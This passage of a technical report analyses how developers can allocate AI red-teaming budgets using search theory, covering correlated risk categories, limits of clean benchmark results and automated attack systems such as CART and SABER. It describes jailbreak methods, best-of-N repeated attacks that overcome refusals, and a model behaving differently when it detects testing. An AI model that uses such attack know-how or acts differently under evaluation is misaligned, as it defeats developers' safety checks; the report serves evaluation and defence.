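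A developer that fixes every flaw could decide on all its campaigns in advance if the categories were independent, but it can do better by waiting for results if they have a common cause. Running both campaigns regardless yields 80. Running the second only after a failure in the first yields 40 + 0.2 × 220 = 84, and starting with the perfect probe yields 107.

A failure in one category can also justify an expensive campaign in another that the developer would otherwise reject. In the four-category example, biology's index is −5,000 if the developer puts the chance of a flaw at 0.004. But suppose this figure is a weighted average of two probabilities, 0.018 if the safeguards are weak and 0.0005 if they are sound. Suppose also that the cyber campaign finds a flaw with probability 0.8 if those same safeguards are weak and 0.05 if they are sound.

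If the cyber campaign finds a flaw, the chance of a biology flaw rises to 0.8 × 0.018 + 0.2 × 0.0005 = 0.0145. Biology's index then rises to about 13,100, well above the 1,000 that the cyber finding is worth, so the developer should test biology too. If the cyber campaign finds nothing, the chance of a biology flaw falls to about 0.0014 and the case for testing biology becomes even weaker. A developer that keeps the indices fixed never tests biology and earns 160 from cyber, while one that recalculates them earns about 195, even if only the worst finding counts.

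Recalculation works well here because the informative campaign was worth running anyway. It fails when a test's only value is what it reveals about other categories, as with the probe.

### Why no index can solve the problem

*Pandora's Box Reopened* (2025) cites a 1974 paper by Rothschild for the point that correlated values usually rule out a simple index, because opening one box changes the searcher's beliefs about the rest. *The Staged Pandora's Box* (Vu, Choi and colleagues, November 2026) proves that no formula can repair the index if it uses only each option's separate distribution.

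The proof compares two situations in which any such formula gives the same result. With the numbers multiplied by 100, box A costs 40 to open and holds either 100 or nothing, with equal probability. Box B opens in two steps that cost 1 each. The first step shows a "yes" or "no" signal with equal probability, and the second reveals a prize that is always worthless. The indices are 20 for A and −2 for B.

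In one situation, the signal is unrelated to A, so looking at it first would waste 1. The searcher should open A right away, which earns 50 − 40 = 10. In the other, the signal is "yes" exactly when A holds the 100. The searcher should pay 1 for the signal and open A only after a "yes", which earns 0.5 × (100 − 40) − 1 = 29.

The costs and the separate distributions are the same in both situations, so a rule that uses only these gives the same first choice in both, and that choice is wrong in one of them. Choosing at random doesn't help, since each situation has a single best first choice and a random rule will sometimes miss it.

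Stopping can go wrong in the same way. If A costs 60, its index is −10, so the index rule stops immediately and earns nothing. Buying the signal first would earn 0.5 × 40 − 1 = 19 on average.

Even with correlation, a searcher who follows the recalculated index never stops too late. Whenever some option's index exceeds the prize in hand, the searcher could pursue that option alone and gain on average. The searcher can still stop too soon, however, which is the more dangerous error for a red team. A developer can therefore trust the rule when it favors more testing, though perhaps not its choice of the next campaign, but when it favors stopping, the developer still has to ask whether some cheap test might change that conclusion.

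Vu and colleagues also give an upper bound on the loss from using the recalculated index. The loss is at most 2Hε, where H is the number of inspections available and ε is the largest average amount by which one result can change the value of the options the searcher has left alone. If results carry no information about other options, ε is zero and the index is optimal.

We can work this out for the two campaigns with a common cause, leaving out the probe. A clean result has probability 0.8 and reduces the other campaign's value from 40 to zero, so ε is 0.8 × 40 = 32. With two campaigns, the bound is 2 × 2 × 32 = 128. The best plan is worth only 40, and recalculation finds it, so the actual loss is zero. The bound is valid but useless here, and Vu and colleagues call it conservative in their examples.

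A small ε at the start of the search isn't enough either, because the condition has to hold after every possible series of results. The paper's example has a signal and two boxes that each hold 100 or nothing. Any two of the three are independent, so every pairwise correlation is zero. But if the signal is "yes", exactly one box holds the 100. Opening a box costs 60 and buying the signal costs 1. Without the signal, neither box is worth opening. After a "yes", the searcher can open one box and, if it is empty, the other, which earns 100 − 60 − 0.5 × 60 = 10 on average. Buying the signal is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4. Studies that correlate benchmarks two at a time cannot detect this kind of dependence.

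There is also no simple threshold at which a developer should start testing for the common cause. In another example, two options depend on the same hidden state, and the searcher can keep an intermediate result from one of them. As the probability of that state rises, the best option to start with switches three times.

### What fast methods can guarantee

If no index is always optimal, the next best thing is a fast method that always comes reasonably close to optimal. Computer scientists have found several, but nearly all apply to a different objective, and most are measured against a restricted kind of plan.

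*Pandora's Box with Correlations* (Chawla, Gergatsouli and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three kinds of plan. A *non-adaptive* plan fixes in advance which boxes to open. A *partially adaptive* plan fixes the order but lets the searcher decide when to stop based on what she finds. A *fully adaptive* plan also lets her choose the next box based on what she has found. A red team has a fully adaptive plan if it moves to biology after a cyber failure and to prompt injection after a clean cyber result.

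The best plan for independent boxes is partially adaptive, meaning that the order is fixed in advance and only the decision to stop depends on what the searcher finds. If the boxes are correlated, a fully adaptive plan, which can also change the order, can do far better, but it can be impossible to learn from past examples. For instance, the contents of the first few boxes might encode the location of the prize, and a searcher would have to see nearly every combination to learn the code. Chawla and colleagues therefore compare their method with the best partially adaptive plan.

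They also change the objective. In their main problem, each box contains a price, as when a shopper compares websites, and the searcher wants to minimise the price she pays plus the cost of searching. Their method first finds a good order for the boxes and then applies a separate rule for when to stop. The expected sum of price and search costs is at most 9.22 times that of the best partially adaptive plan.

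*Weitzman's Rule for Pandora's Box with Correlations* (Gergatsouli and Tzamos, 2023) gets better guarantees from a simpler method, which recalculates Weitzman's index after every box. One version updates only on the fact that the search is still going on, and its factor is 4.43. The other updates on the exact contents of the opened box, and its factor is 5.83. These factors are upper limits on how badly each version can do, so they don't show that the full update performs worse in a typical case. The partial update has a practical advantage, because a searcher can learn it from a moderate number of past examples, which is impossible for the full update.

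Bansal, Huang and Zhu (2025), in *Optimal 4-Approximation for the Correlated Pandora's Problem*, reduced the factor to 4. Their motivating example is a company that runs small trials of different designs for its next language model before committing to an expensive training run. If a design does badly with one training method, other combinations that include either will probably do badly too. The algorithm opens boxes in a random order, weighted towards those favoured in the solution to a relaxed version of the problem. It stops once the time spent, on a suitable scale, reaches half of the lowest price found. No fast method can guarantee a factor below 4 unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

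*Approximating Pandora's Box with Correlations* (Chawla, Gergatsouli and colleagues, 2021) shows that finding a near-optimal fully adaptive plan is about as hard as Uniform Decision Tree, a well-known problem of identifying which of several equally likely hypotheses is true with as few tests as possible. The best fast method known is guaranteed to come within a certain factor of the optimum, but that factor grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of possible scenarios. It is not known whether a fast method can guarantee a constant factor.

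| Work | Objective | Compared with | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chawla and colleagues, 2020 | Lowest price plus search cost | Best partially adaptive plan | At most 9.22 times the total |
| Gergatsouli and Tzamos | Lowest price plus search cost | Best partially adaptive plan | 4.43 or 5.83 times, depending on the update |
| Bansal and colleagues | Lowest price plus search cost | Best partially adaptive plan | 4 times |
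| Chawla and colleagues, 2021 | Lowest price plus search cost | Best fully adaptive plan | Roughly the logarithm of the number of scenarios |
| Chawla and colleagues, 2020 | Highest prize minus search cost | Best non-adaptive plan | No constant factor unless P = NP |

Only the last row matches Weitzman's problem and the red-teaming examples. Even the simplest kind of plan is too hard to approximate when the aim is to maximise the prize minus the cost, because the two amounts may be nearly equal. If the best plan finds a prize of 100 at a cost of 90, it earns 10. A plan that finds the same prize at a cost of 99 spends 10% more but earns only 1.

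Restating the developer's aim as a loss to be minimised doesn't solve this problem. In the common-cause example, suppose the developer loses 400 if it finds no flaw. Doing nothing then gives a loss of 400, while the best plan, which starts with the probe, gives an average total loss of 400 − 62.2 = 337.8. The loss from doing nothing is only 1.18 times that of the best plan, so a method that guarantees a loss at most 4 times the minimum could still recommend no testing at all.

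These hardness results are about large problems. A developer with a handful of categories doesn't need an approximation. With four categories, each either untested, found to have a serious flaw or found clean, there are 3⁴ = 81 possible situations. Even ten categories give only 59,049, and an ordinary computer can find the exact best plan by working backwards from the end.

It does need the joint probabilities, which are much harder to obtain. A complete description of ten categories requires 1,023 probabilities. A model with one common cause, either present or absent, requires only 21: the probability of the cause and two probabilities for each category. Chawla and colleagues (2021) study a more general form of this structure, in which a hidden scenario determines the distribution in every box and the boxes are otherwise independent. Once the searcher knows the scenario, she can follow Weitzman's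 rule. Identifying the scenario is hard, because any single box may provide little evidence about it.

Even 21 numbers are hard to estimate from a few releases. If cyber flaws occur in 20% of models and biology flaws in 2%, at most 2% of models, or one release in 50, can have both. A developer will therefore rarely have seen both flaws in the same model, which would be the most informative evidence about how the categories are linked. It has to rely on engineering knowledge, such as which categories use the same classifier, or on experiments, such as weakening one safeguard and checking which categories get worse.

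### The recalculated index in practice

The best practical evidence about recalculating the index comes from Bayesian optimization, a way of searching for good settings of a complex system. The searcher builds a statistical model of how performance depends on the settings. Similar settings usually perform similarly, so the result of each trial helps predict the others. Xie and colleagues (2024) explain that Weitzman's theorem doesn't cover this case. They update the model after each trial and calculate the index from the updated distributions.

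In the experiments, the recalculated index matched or beat the strongest competing methods on most problems of moderate size and difficulty. It did about as well as the others on easy problems with few settings and on very hard problems with many. Most of these experiments had a fixed budget, so they are better evidence about how to choose the next trial than about when to stop.

In *Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization*, Xie, Cai and colleagues (2026) study a rule that stops the search once the best result so far is at least as good as every recalculated index. They show that this is the same as stopping when no single further trial has an expected improvement greater than its cost. The rule would therefore never run the probe in the common-cause example, because the probe can't improve on the best find by itself and so has an expected improvement of zero.

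The only general guarantee is that the searcher does no worse on average, after costs, than if she had stopped after the first trial. Xie and colleagues show that this guarantee can't be improved in the worst case, because trials may be so expensive that stopping immediately is best. It is still very weak. In the common-cause example, recalculation earns 40, the same as the developer would earn by running one campaign and stopping. The plan that ignores the correlation earns 36, which is less than the guaranteed amount.

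The experimental results are better than the guarantee. In simulations with eight settings, the rule came close to the best stopping point in hindsight. Xie and colleagues also tried it on 35 machine-learning tuning tasks. Among seven stopping rules, it ranked in the top three on 21 to 28 of them, depending on the cost level and how the searcher chose trials. On a separate benchmark for designing neural networks, simpler rules, including one that stops after several trials in a row without improvement, did better on two of the three datasets.

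These successes may not carry over to red-teaming. In Bayesian optimization, every trial is a candidate solution, so the searcher learns about other settings while looking for a good one. A red team may have tests that provide only information. The searcher can also run many trials. Early in a search, the statistical model is so unstable that it can trigger a stop by mistake, so Xie and colleagues don't let their rule stop the search during the first 20 evaluations. A developer with four campaigns would finish all of them before such a rule could take effect.

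A developer in that position would do better to list the safeguards that several categories share and estimate the cost of a cheap test for each. It can then compare the index plan with the few plans that start with one of these tests, using a rough estimate of how much more likely a flaw becomes if the safeguard is weak. In the common-cause example, the comparison takes a few lines of arithmetic, and choosing the better plan raises the expected value from 40 to 62.2.

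## What if a clean result does not prove a category safe?

In the four-category example, a campaign always finds a serious flaw if there is one. Weitzman similarly assumes that opening a box reveals its exact prize. In real campaigns, testers try far fewer attacks than the model will face after release, so a clean result may just mean that they tried the wrong ones. For example, the long bug bounty on Fable 5 produced no universal jailbreak, although the AI Security Institute made progress towards one.

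A clean result lowers the probability of a flaw, but not to zero, so the same category may be worth testing again.

### Repeated campaigns in one category

Suppose a category has a serious flaw with probability p, and each campaign finds it with probability d if it is there. Suppose also that campaigns never raise false alarms and that each has the same chance of success whatever the earlier ones tried. A flawed model then passes k campaigns in a row with probability (1 − d)ᵏ, while a sound model always passes. After k clean campaigns, the probability of a flaw is

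pₖ = p(1 − d)ᵏ ÷ [p(1 − d)ᵏ + 1 − p]

For cyber, p is 0.20. If d is 0.5, one clean campaign lowers the probability to 0.10 ÷ 0.90 = 0.111, and a second lowers it to 0.05 ÷ 0.85 = 0.059. The next campaign costs 40 and has an expected benefit of pₖ × d × 1,000 if the developer fixes what the campaign finds.

| Cyber campaign | Chance of a flaw beforehand | Expected benefit | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
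| First | 0.200 | 100 | 60 |
| Second, after one clean result | 0.111 | 56 | 16 |
| Third, after two clean results | 0.059 | 29 | −11 |

The first two campaigns are worth more than they cost, and the third is not. The whole plan is worth 60 + 0.9 × 15.6 ≈ 74, less than half the 160 that a perfect test would be worth.

A developer that stops after two clean campaigns still has a 5.9% chance of releasing a flawed model, with an expected loss of about 59. It stops only because another campaign of the same kind would cost more than the loss it would be expected to prevent. A cheaper or more accurate test could still be worth running.

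The formula is too optimistic if a team keeps missing the same flaws. Suppose that a particular team can easily find half of all possible cyber flaws, but its methods can't find the other half. If a flaw exists, the first campaign again finds it half the time, and a clean result again lowers the probability to 0.111. But the team can't find any flaw that remains, so a second campaign by the same people wastes 40 and leaves the probability at 0.111. A repeat is worth most when the testers or their methods change. For Astra, OpenAI reran the jailbreaks found in earlier testing periods, which shows whether the fixes hold. It also carried out new rounds of automated red-teaming with its latest attack models, which could find flaws that the old attacks would miss.

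### Moving between categories and coming back

The mathematics of looking for a lost object covers searches that can miss their target. Lidbetter (2025), in *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games*, describes a problem that David Blackwell and W. L. Black solved independently in the 1960s. An object lies in one of several boxes. Looking in a box takes a known time and finds the object with a known probability if it is there. To find it as quickly as possible on average, the searcher should always choose the box with the highest value of

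(current probability that the object is there) × (chance of detecting it) ÷ (time a look takes)

The proof relies on the fact that each successive look in a given box has a fixed overall probability of being the one that finds the object, no matter when it takes place. The searcher therefore does best to take looks in decreasing order of overall probability per unit of time. This order is always possible because each failed look in a box makes the next look there less likely to find the object.

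As a result, the searcher switches between boxes. With two identical boxes and a detection chance of one half, one failed look lowers the probability for the searched box from 1/2 to 1/3 and raises the other's to 2/3. The searcher then looks in the other box, and if that look fails too, the probabilities are equal again. With four identical boxes, the expected number of looks is 2.5 if detection is perfect and 6.5 if a look in the right box misses half the time.

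Red-teaming differs from this problem because several categories may have flaws at once and the losses are unequal. If the categories are independent, a clean cyber campaign also doesn't make a biology flaw more likely, whereas a failed look in one box raises the probability for the others. But a developer that fixes every flaw it finds and doesn't know when its money will run out can still rank campaigns by expected benefit per unit of cost, which is now pₖ × d × loss ÷ cost. If d = 0.5 in every category and all earlier campaigns in the category were clean, the ratios are as follows.

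| Category | First campaign | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 5.0 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Cyber | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.7 | | |
| Biology | 2.0 | 1.01 | 0.5 | | |
| Sabotage | 1.7 | 0.9 | | | |

The developer tests prompt injection twice and then cyber. A third prompt-injection campaign and the first biology campaign tie for next place, followed by sabotage. The developer then returns to cyber, prompt injection and finally biology, where the second campaign is worth barely more than it costs. If every result is clean, the developer runs nine campaigns at a total cost of 380, compared with 210 for one campaign in each category.

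Under Pandora's rule, the developer also returns to categories it has already tested if only the worst finding counts. The index of the next campaign is then the loss minus c ÷ (pₖ × d). Biology's index starts at 20,000 − 100/0.01 = 10,000, but one clean campaign lowers it to 200. The developer then tests sabotage, at 1,600, and cyber, at 600. If both are clean, it tests cyber again at 280 and then returns to biology. In Weitzman's original problem, Pandora returns to a box only to collect its prize. The version of her rule for boxes with several stages also covers this search, because Vu and colleagues prove that version optimal for independent options even if any stage may produce a prize.

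### How much a clean result can show

For a fixed list of prompts, the value of d in these calculations follows from the length of the list and the *harm rate*, the share of such prompts that would produce a harmful answer. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the prompts are independent, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 99.5% for a model with a harm rate of 1%, 41% at a rate of 0.1%, and 5% at 0.01%.

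Kaur (2026) studies this limit in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* and calls it the *evidential ceiling*, the most that any single result could change a person's belief about whether the model's risk is elevated or acceptable, given a set amount of testing. A result's *likelihood ratio* is its probability if the risk is elevated divided by its probability if the risk is acceptable. Multiplying the prior odds of elevated risk by this ratio gives the new odds, so a result with a ratio of 1 provides no evidence.

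Kaur defines separate ceilings for how strongly a result can support safety and how strongly it can support danger. A test in which every prompt produced harm would be overwhelming evidence of danger, but that possibility doesn't affect the strength of the evidence from a clean result. Rescoring or regrouping the same answers afterwards doesn't raise either ceiling.

For n clean prompts, the ratio is

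[(1 − elevated rate) ÷ (1 − acceptable rate)]ⁿ

Kaur takes the acceptable rate to be half the elevated one, because safety reports often claim improvements of about that size. If the elevated rate is 0.1% and the acceptable rate is 0.05%, 520 clean prompts give a likelihood ratio of 0.77. Someone who initially considered the two rates equally likely should lower the probability of the elevated rate only from 50% to 44%.

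Clean results are much more informative about common harms. If the elevated rate is 1%, 458 clean prompts reduce the odds of elevated risk tenfold, so AdvBench is long enough. The number needed grows in inverse proportion to the rate:

| Elevated harm rate | Clean prompts needed for a tenfold update |
|---|---|
| 1% | 458 |
| 0.1% | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 460,514 |

If nobody can run more than 100,000 prompts, nobody can reach the last figure. Kaur argues that developers should stop building longer benchmarks for harms that rare and rely on other evidence. Kaur doesn't say which dangers are this rare, because nobody has good measurements of the rates for chemical or biological weapons.

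These numbers depend on which hypotheses are compared. If the alternative to a 1% rate is a model that never produces the harm, a tenfold update takes about 230 prompts instead of 458. The two figures are of the same order of magnitude, so the conclusion about rare harms does not change.

Kaur compares the evidence from a clean run of 520 prompts with the evidence from a run with a single harmful answer. If the elevated rate is 1%, the clean run carries 1.4 times as much evidence, but both results favour the safer hypothesis, because a model with that rate would be expected to give about five harmful answers. For elevated rates below about 0.13%, the single failure is the stronger evidence, and it favours the elevated rate. Another point in the paper is more useful for catastrophic abilities. A harmful output that testers can reproduce shows that the model is capable of it, but no number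 of clean prompts can show that it is incapable.

Real benchmarks provide weaker evidence than the formula suggests, because many of their prompts are variations on a few templates. If prompts come in groups of ten and results within a group have a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts carry about as much information as 274 independent ones. The prompts may also differ from those the model will receive after release. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries. On two measures of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. However, the queries came from ordinary chats, and the benchmarks might be closer than those queries to what attackers send.

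### Discrimination and success rates

A skilled red team can get around the limit on passive benchmarks. Kaur describes any testing procedure by the chance q₁ that it elicits harm from a model with elevated risk and the chance q₀ that it elicits harm from an acceptable model. A clean result then has a likelihood ratio of (1 − q₁) ÷ (1 − q₀). In the earlier calculations, d is q₁ and q₀ is zero.

Suppose a campaign has a probability q₁ of 0.9 of succeeding against a dangerous model and a probability q₀ of 0.1 of appearing to succeed against a safe one. One clean campaign then reduces the odds of elevated risk ninefold. A benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to do the same at a harm rate of 0.1%. If q₀ were instead 0.85, perhaps because the graders count harmless answers as harmful, the campaign would still succeed against 90% of dangerous models, but its results would be almost worthless.

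In the cyber category, the prior chance of a flaw is 20%. A clean result lowers it to 2.7% with the sharper campaign, but only to 14% with the other. A reported failure raises it to 69% with the sharper campaign and to 21% with the other. A developer that compared the campaigns only by how often they detect flaws in dangerous models would rate them equal. Kaur chose these rates for illustration, so they don't describe any real red team.

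The formula is also easy to abuse, because a team can greatly exaggerate its evidence by counting every prompt as a trial. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, adapting each to the previous answer, has run one trial. For a second trial, someone else has to start from the beginning without knowing what the first expert tried.

To estimate q₁, a developer needs a *positive control*, a model known to have the dangerous ability. Companies often have one, such as a version without harmlessness training, but Kaur finds that they almost never report how often their tests catch it. Estimating q₀ is harder still, because it requires a model known to be acceptable. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, in which case success against a control overstates how strongly a clean result indicates safety.

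Even with controls, the estimate may be too rough to settle how many campaigns to buy. Suppose a team tests ten models with known cyber flaws and catches five. The 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 0.19 to 0.81. At 0.5, two cyber campaigns repay their cost. At 0.81, only the first does, because a clean result leaves little for the second to find. At 0.19, even the first isn't worth its cost of 40. A developer that assumes 0.5 and buys two campaigns would therefore buy too many if the true rate were at either end of the interval.

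### Forecasting failures that testers have not seen

A test that records only whether each answer was harmful misses how close the model came to failing when it refused. A prompt that the model refuses 999 times in 1,000 usually looks the same in a single trial as one it would always refuse. Small chances of failure add up after release. If users send 100,000 queries that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63%.

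In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these near misses to predict failures that have not yet occurred. They estimate each query's *elicitation probability*, the share of responses that would show the harmful behaviour if the query were repeated many times. The riskiest of 10,000 queries will usually be worse than the riskiest of 100, and they found that the increase follows a regular pattern. They convert each probability p to the score −log(−log p), take the ten highest scores in the test set, and fit a straight line relating the score to the logarithm of the number of queries. They then extend the line to forecast the highest score among a much larger number of queries. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, justifies this method.

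In the main experiment, a helpful-only version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. They tested four models and usually measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute.

The forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average. A simpler method, which fits a curve to all the queries instead of the riskiest ten, was off by a factor of about 250. The new method came within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so its average error reflects some very large misses. Its forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method. This matters for safety because a developer is more likely to release a model when the forecast is too low.

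In a smaller and more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained key information. Their predictions were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether some query would succeed more than half the time.

They also tested whether forecasts can help a red team decide how to spend its computing budget. The team wants to find the most effective query and can have either a cheap model, Haiku, or an expensive one, Sonnet, write the attacks. It sees 100 to 1,000 queries from each model and must then commit the rest of its budget to one model, which might buy 50,000 queries from Haiku or 5,000 from Sonnet. Across 223 settings, the forecast picked the better model 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that won more often. When the two results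 differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecast was right 79% of the time.

This is close to the problem of choosing the next campaign, and the improvement is modest. The forecasts tended to be too high, and the error grew as they extended to more queries, which matters when the two options involve very different numbers of queries. The forecasts also assume that queries after release resemble those in the test. Attackers who adapt to the model's answers would break that assumption. The researchers could check forecasts only up to about 1,000 times the size of the test set, while deployed models handle billions of queries a day.

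A model that passes a test can also fail later when an attacker repeats the same request. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) predicts how many harmful requests will succeed at least once if an attacker tries each of them N times. Reusing the success rate observed for each request underestimates this number. Suppose a request works 0.5% of the time. It has a 61% chance of failing in all of the first 100 tries, which would give an observed success rate of zero, but a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 tries.

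Their estimator, SABER, treats the success rates of the different requests as draws from a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. It fits the curve to the number of successes for each request. The share of requests that have still not succeeded after N tries then falls roughly in proportion to N^(−α), where α comes from the fitted curve. If F is the share still unbroken after n tries, the prediction for a larger N is

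share broken = 1 − F × (n/N)^α

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, using three kinds of attack, two target models and two automated judges. From 100 tries per request, SABER predicted the share of requests broken after 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the simple method. SABER's worst prediction was 82.5%, when the true figure was 88.6%. With only 40 of the requests to fit on, its average error rose to 2.9 points.

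The ranking of attacks can change with the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, randomly altering the letters in a prompt worked less often on the first try than ADV-LLM, a model trained to write attacks. By 15 tries the random changes had overtaken ADV-LLM, and by 1,000 they had succeeded on 93% of the requests, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM. A red team that chose between the two after a few tries would have picked ADV-LLM and underestimated what a persistent attacker can do.

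SABER extrapolates only tenfold here, and to failures that are common by the end of that range. If no request succeeds in any try, the best-fitting curve puts every success rate at zero and the method predicts permanent safety, so it can't help with an entirely clean campaign. The method of Jones and colleagues can help if the team can measure the small probabilities behind the refusals.

Newer work studies still rarer events. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers outputs with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, which would take too much computing power to study by ordinary sampling. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) presents a method for provoking extreme resource use and estimating how often it occurs, and tests it on ten open-weight and two frontier models. Estimates like these could eventually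 supply the harm rates that Kaur's formula takes as given.

### Inspection in stages

A developer can also run a cheap test first and pay for a full campaign only if the result is worrying. Take the automated scan that raises an alarm on 80% of models with a cyber flaw and 10% of sound ones. Suppose it costs 5 and must come before the full cyber campaign, which costs 40 and always finds a flaw if there is one. Suppose also that only the worst finding counts.

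The recursion in Vu and colleagues gives the index by working backwards from the last stage. After an alarm, the chance of a flaw is 0.667 and the index of the full campaign is 1,000 − 40/0.667 = 940. After a quiet scan, the chance is 0.053 and the index is 240. The next step is to cap the prize at these values, as in the short proof of Pandora's rule. The capped prize is 940 if there is both an alarm and a flaw, which has probability 0.16. It is 240 if there is a flaw but no alarm, which has probability 0.04, and otherwise it is zero. The index of the unscanned category is the z at which the capped prize exceeds z by 5 on average, since 5 is the cost of the scan:

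0.16 × (940 − z) = 5, so z is about 909

Without the scan, cyber's index is 800. The compulsory scan lowers the category's value on its own from 160 to 155, but moves it up the order because the developer can now stop after the scan without running the full campaign. If the scan raises an alarm, the developer goes on to the full campaign. If the scan is quiet, the developer first turns to any other category with an index above 240 and may return to cyber later.

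The problem becomes much harder if the developer may skip the scan. The better first step then depends on what it has already found elsewhere:

- If its worst finding so far is worth less than 365, it should run the full campaign at once, because it would probably want to do so even after a quiet scan.
- If that finding is worth between 365 and 909, it should scan first and continue only after an alarm.
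- If it is worth more than 909, cyber is no longer worth testing.

A fixed index for each action can't express this, because the ranking of the scan and the full campaign depends on a result from another category. The index theorem covers options that develop in one fixed way once the searcher picks them, and fails when she must also choose how to proceed. Aouad, Ji and Shaposhnik (2025), in *The Pandora's Box Problem with Sequential Inspections*, prove that finding the best policy is NP-hard when partial inspection is optional. *The Gittins Index* attributes the difficulty of a related problem, in which Pandora may take a box unopened, to this additional choice.

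Aouad and colleagues show that a simple stopping rule still holds: the searcher should stop exactly when the best prize in hand is at least as large as every threshold. Each way of inspecting each box has its own threshold. Otherwise, if the highest threshold belongs to a full inspection, she should carry out that inspection. The best action can be unclear only when the highest threshold belongs to a partial inspection. In their numerical experiments, the thresholds determined the best action in more than 92% of situations on average.

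Ignoring cheap inspections altogether can greatly reduce what a searcher earns. In one example, there are many boxes, each equally likely to hold 110 or nothing, and opening one costs 100. Opening a box without inspecting it is not worthwhile, because the expected prize is only 55. If a nearly free inspection reveals whether a box holds the prize, the searcher inspects two boxes on average, opens the one with the prize and earns almost 10.

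For larger problems, they recommend deciding in advance whether the first look at each box will be partial or full, and then following the thresholds. In their experiments, the best plan of this kind came very close to the optimum. A developer with four categories and one scan for each doesn't need this shortcut. Each category can be in one of five states: untouched, scanned with an alarm, scanned without an alarm, fully tested with a flaw found, or fully tested with no flaw found. Four categories therefore have 5⁴ = 625 combinations, few enough for a computer to find the best plan by working backwards.

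The difficulty also disappears if every finding counts, the categories are independent and the budget isn't binding, because the developer can then plan each category separately. In cyber, it should skip the scan, since the full campaign is worth 40 even after a clean scan. In biology, a scan with the same accuracy and cost is just worth buying. It avoids the full campaign's cost of 100 in 88.6% of cases, for an expected saving of 88.6, but it misses a fifth of the flaws, which loses 80 of expected benefit. Subtracting the scan's cost of 5 leaves a gain of 3.6. If the scan missed a quarter of the flaws, the developer should go straight to the full campaign.

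## How well do existing methods for steering a red-teaming budget work?

When language models write the attacks, a red team can run thousands of tests and use early results to decide where to direct later ones. Several research groups have built systems that do this. None of the systems described here uses Pandora's index, and most have a different aim, so their good results are not evidence for the index.

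### CART

*CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) presents a system from Microsoft Research that uses each test result to choose the next test. The system uses three language models. The Challenger writes a test, the Target is the model or agent under test, and the Judge decides whether the Target failed and how seriously.

The default list has 12 risk categories, including prompt injection, hallucination and over-refusal (blocking harmless requests). A run begins by going through the categories one by one. After that, every fourth test starts from a stored case if one is available. For most of the others, CART chooses the category by *Thompson sampling*. For each category, it draws a random number from the distribution

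Beta(f + 1, n − f + 1)

where n is the number of tests so far in that category and f is the number of failures they found. The category with the highest draw comes next. A category with few tests has a wide distribution, so it sometimes wins without having produced any failures, while a category with many failures wins often. The Challenger then writes a test that must differ from recent ones, the Target responds, and the Judge's verdict updates n and f.

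In a 99-round run against a strong chat model, the first 12 tests, one per category, found nothing, and the 13th produced the first failure. Of the 87 tests after that first pass, 58 went to the two weakest categories and 29 to the other ten, or about three each. Including the first pass, each of those ten categories got about four tests. If a flaw in one of them shows up in 5% of tests, four tests would miss it 81% of the time.

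Zhang and colleagues compared CART with a baseline that sends stored prompts to the Target unchanged and uses the same Judge. CART produced a higher failure rate than the baseline for every Target that had one, on all three collections of test cases. For GLM-5.2, the difference was about 15 percentage points on a collection drawn from public benchmarks. The gap was widest for agents that use tools, where the stored prompts produced almost no failures.

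The most detailed figures are for Kimi K2.6. Seven models each served as Challenger and as Judge, which gives 49 combinations. Fixed prompts produced failure rates between 0 and 5.5%, depending on the Judge, while CART produced rates between 8.1% and 77%. The main experiments used Claude Opus 4.8 as Challenger and Gemini 3.1 Pro as Judge. With that pairing, the rates were 4.1% for fixed prompts and 9.7% for CART.

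It is unclear how much of the gain comes from steering. CART uses past results to choose categories, but unlike the baseline, it also has a capable model write new tests. The test writing may well matter more than the steering. In the Kimi experiment, the choice of Challenger accounted for 74% of the variation in failure rates and the choice of Judge for 6%. Average failure rates ranged from 13% with Gemini as Challenger to 58% with GPT-5.5. The paper doesn't include a version of CART that writes new tests but spreads them evenly over the categories, which would show what Thompson sampling adds.

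The budgets also differed. In one of the main experiments, CART had 1,000 rounds, while the collection behind it held only 76 prompts to replay. The paper gives no confidence intervals, and Zhang and colleagues call the gaps descriptive.

CART did not always find more risk. On the public benchmarks, the paper compares average risk scores for seven models on three abilities, and the score was lower with CART in 8 of the 21 comparisons. Four of those eight concern safe tool use. Small differences mean little because the two methods ran different tests, but a search that concentrates on some weaknesses can miss others that a fixed list would catch.

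Zhang and colleagues also warn that CART's failure rates do not measure how common failures are. Suppose a model fails 50% of tests in one category and 1% in another. Splitting the tests evenly gives an overall failure rate of 25.5%, while a search that sends 90% of its tests to the first category gives 45.1%. Reporting each category separately removes this distortion, but it doesn't correct for the Challenger learning to write more effective tests within a category.

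A stable rate can still be misleading. With GPT-5.5 as Challenger, the average rate across the seven Judges moved by only 0.1 points between the 225th and 285th tests, but the rate settled at 27.7% with Claude as Judge and at 77.0% with Gemini.

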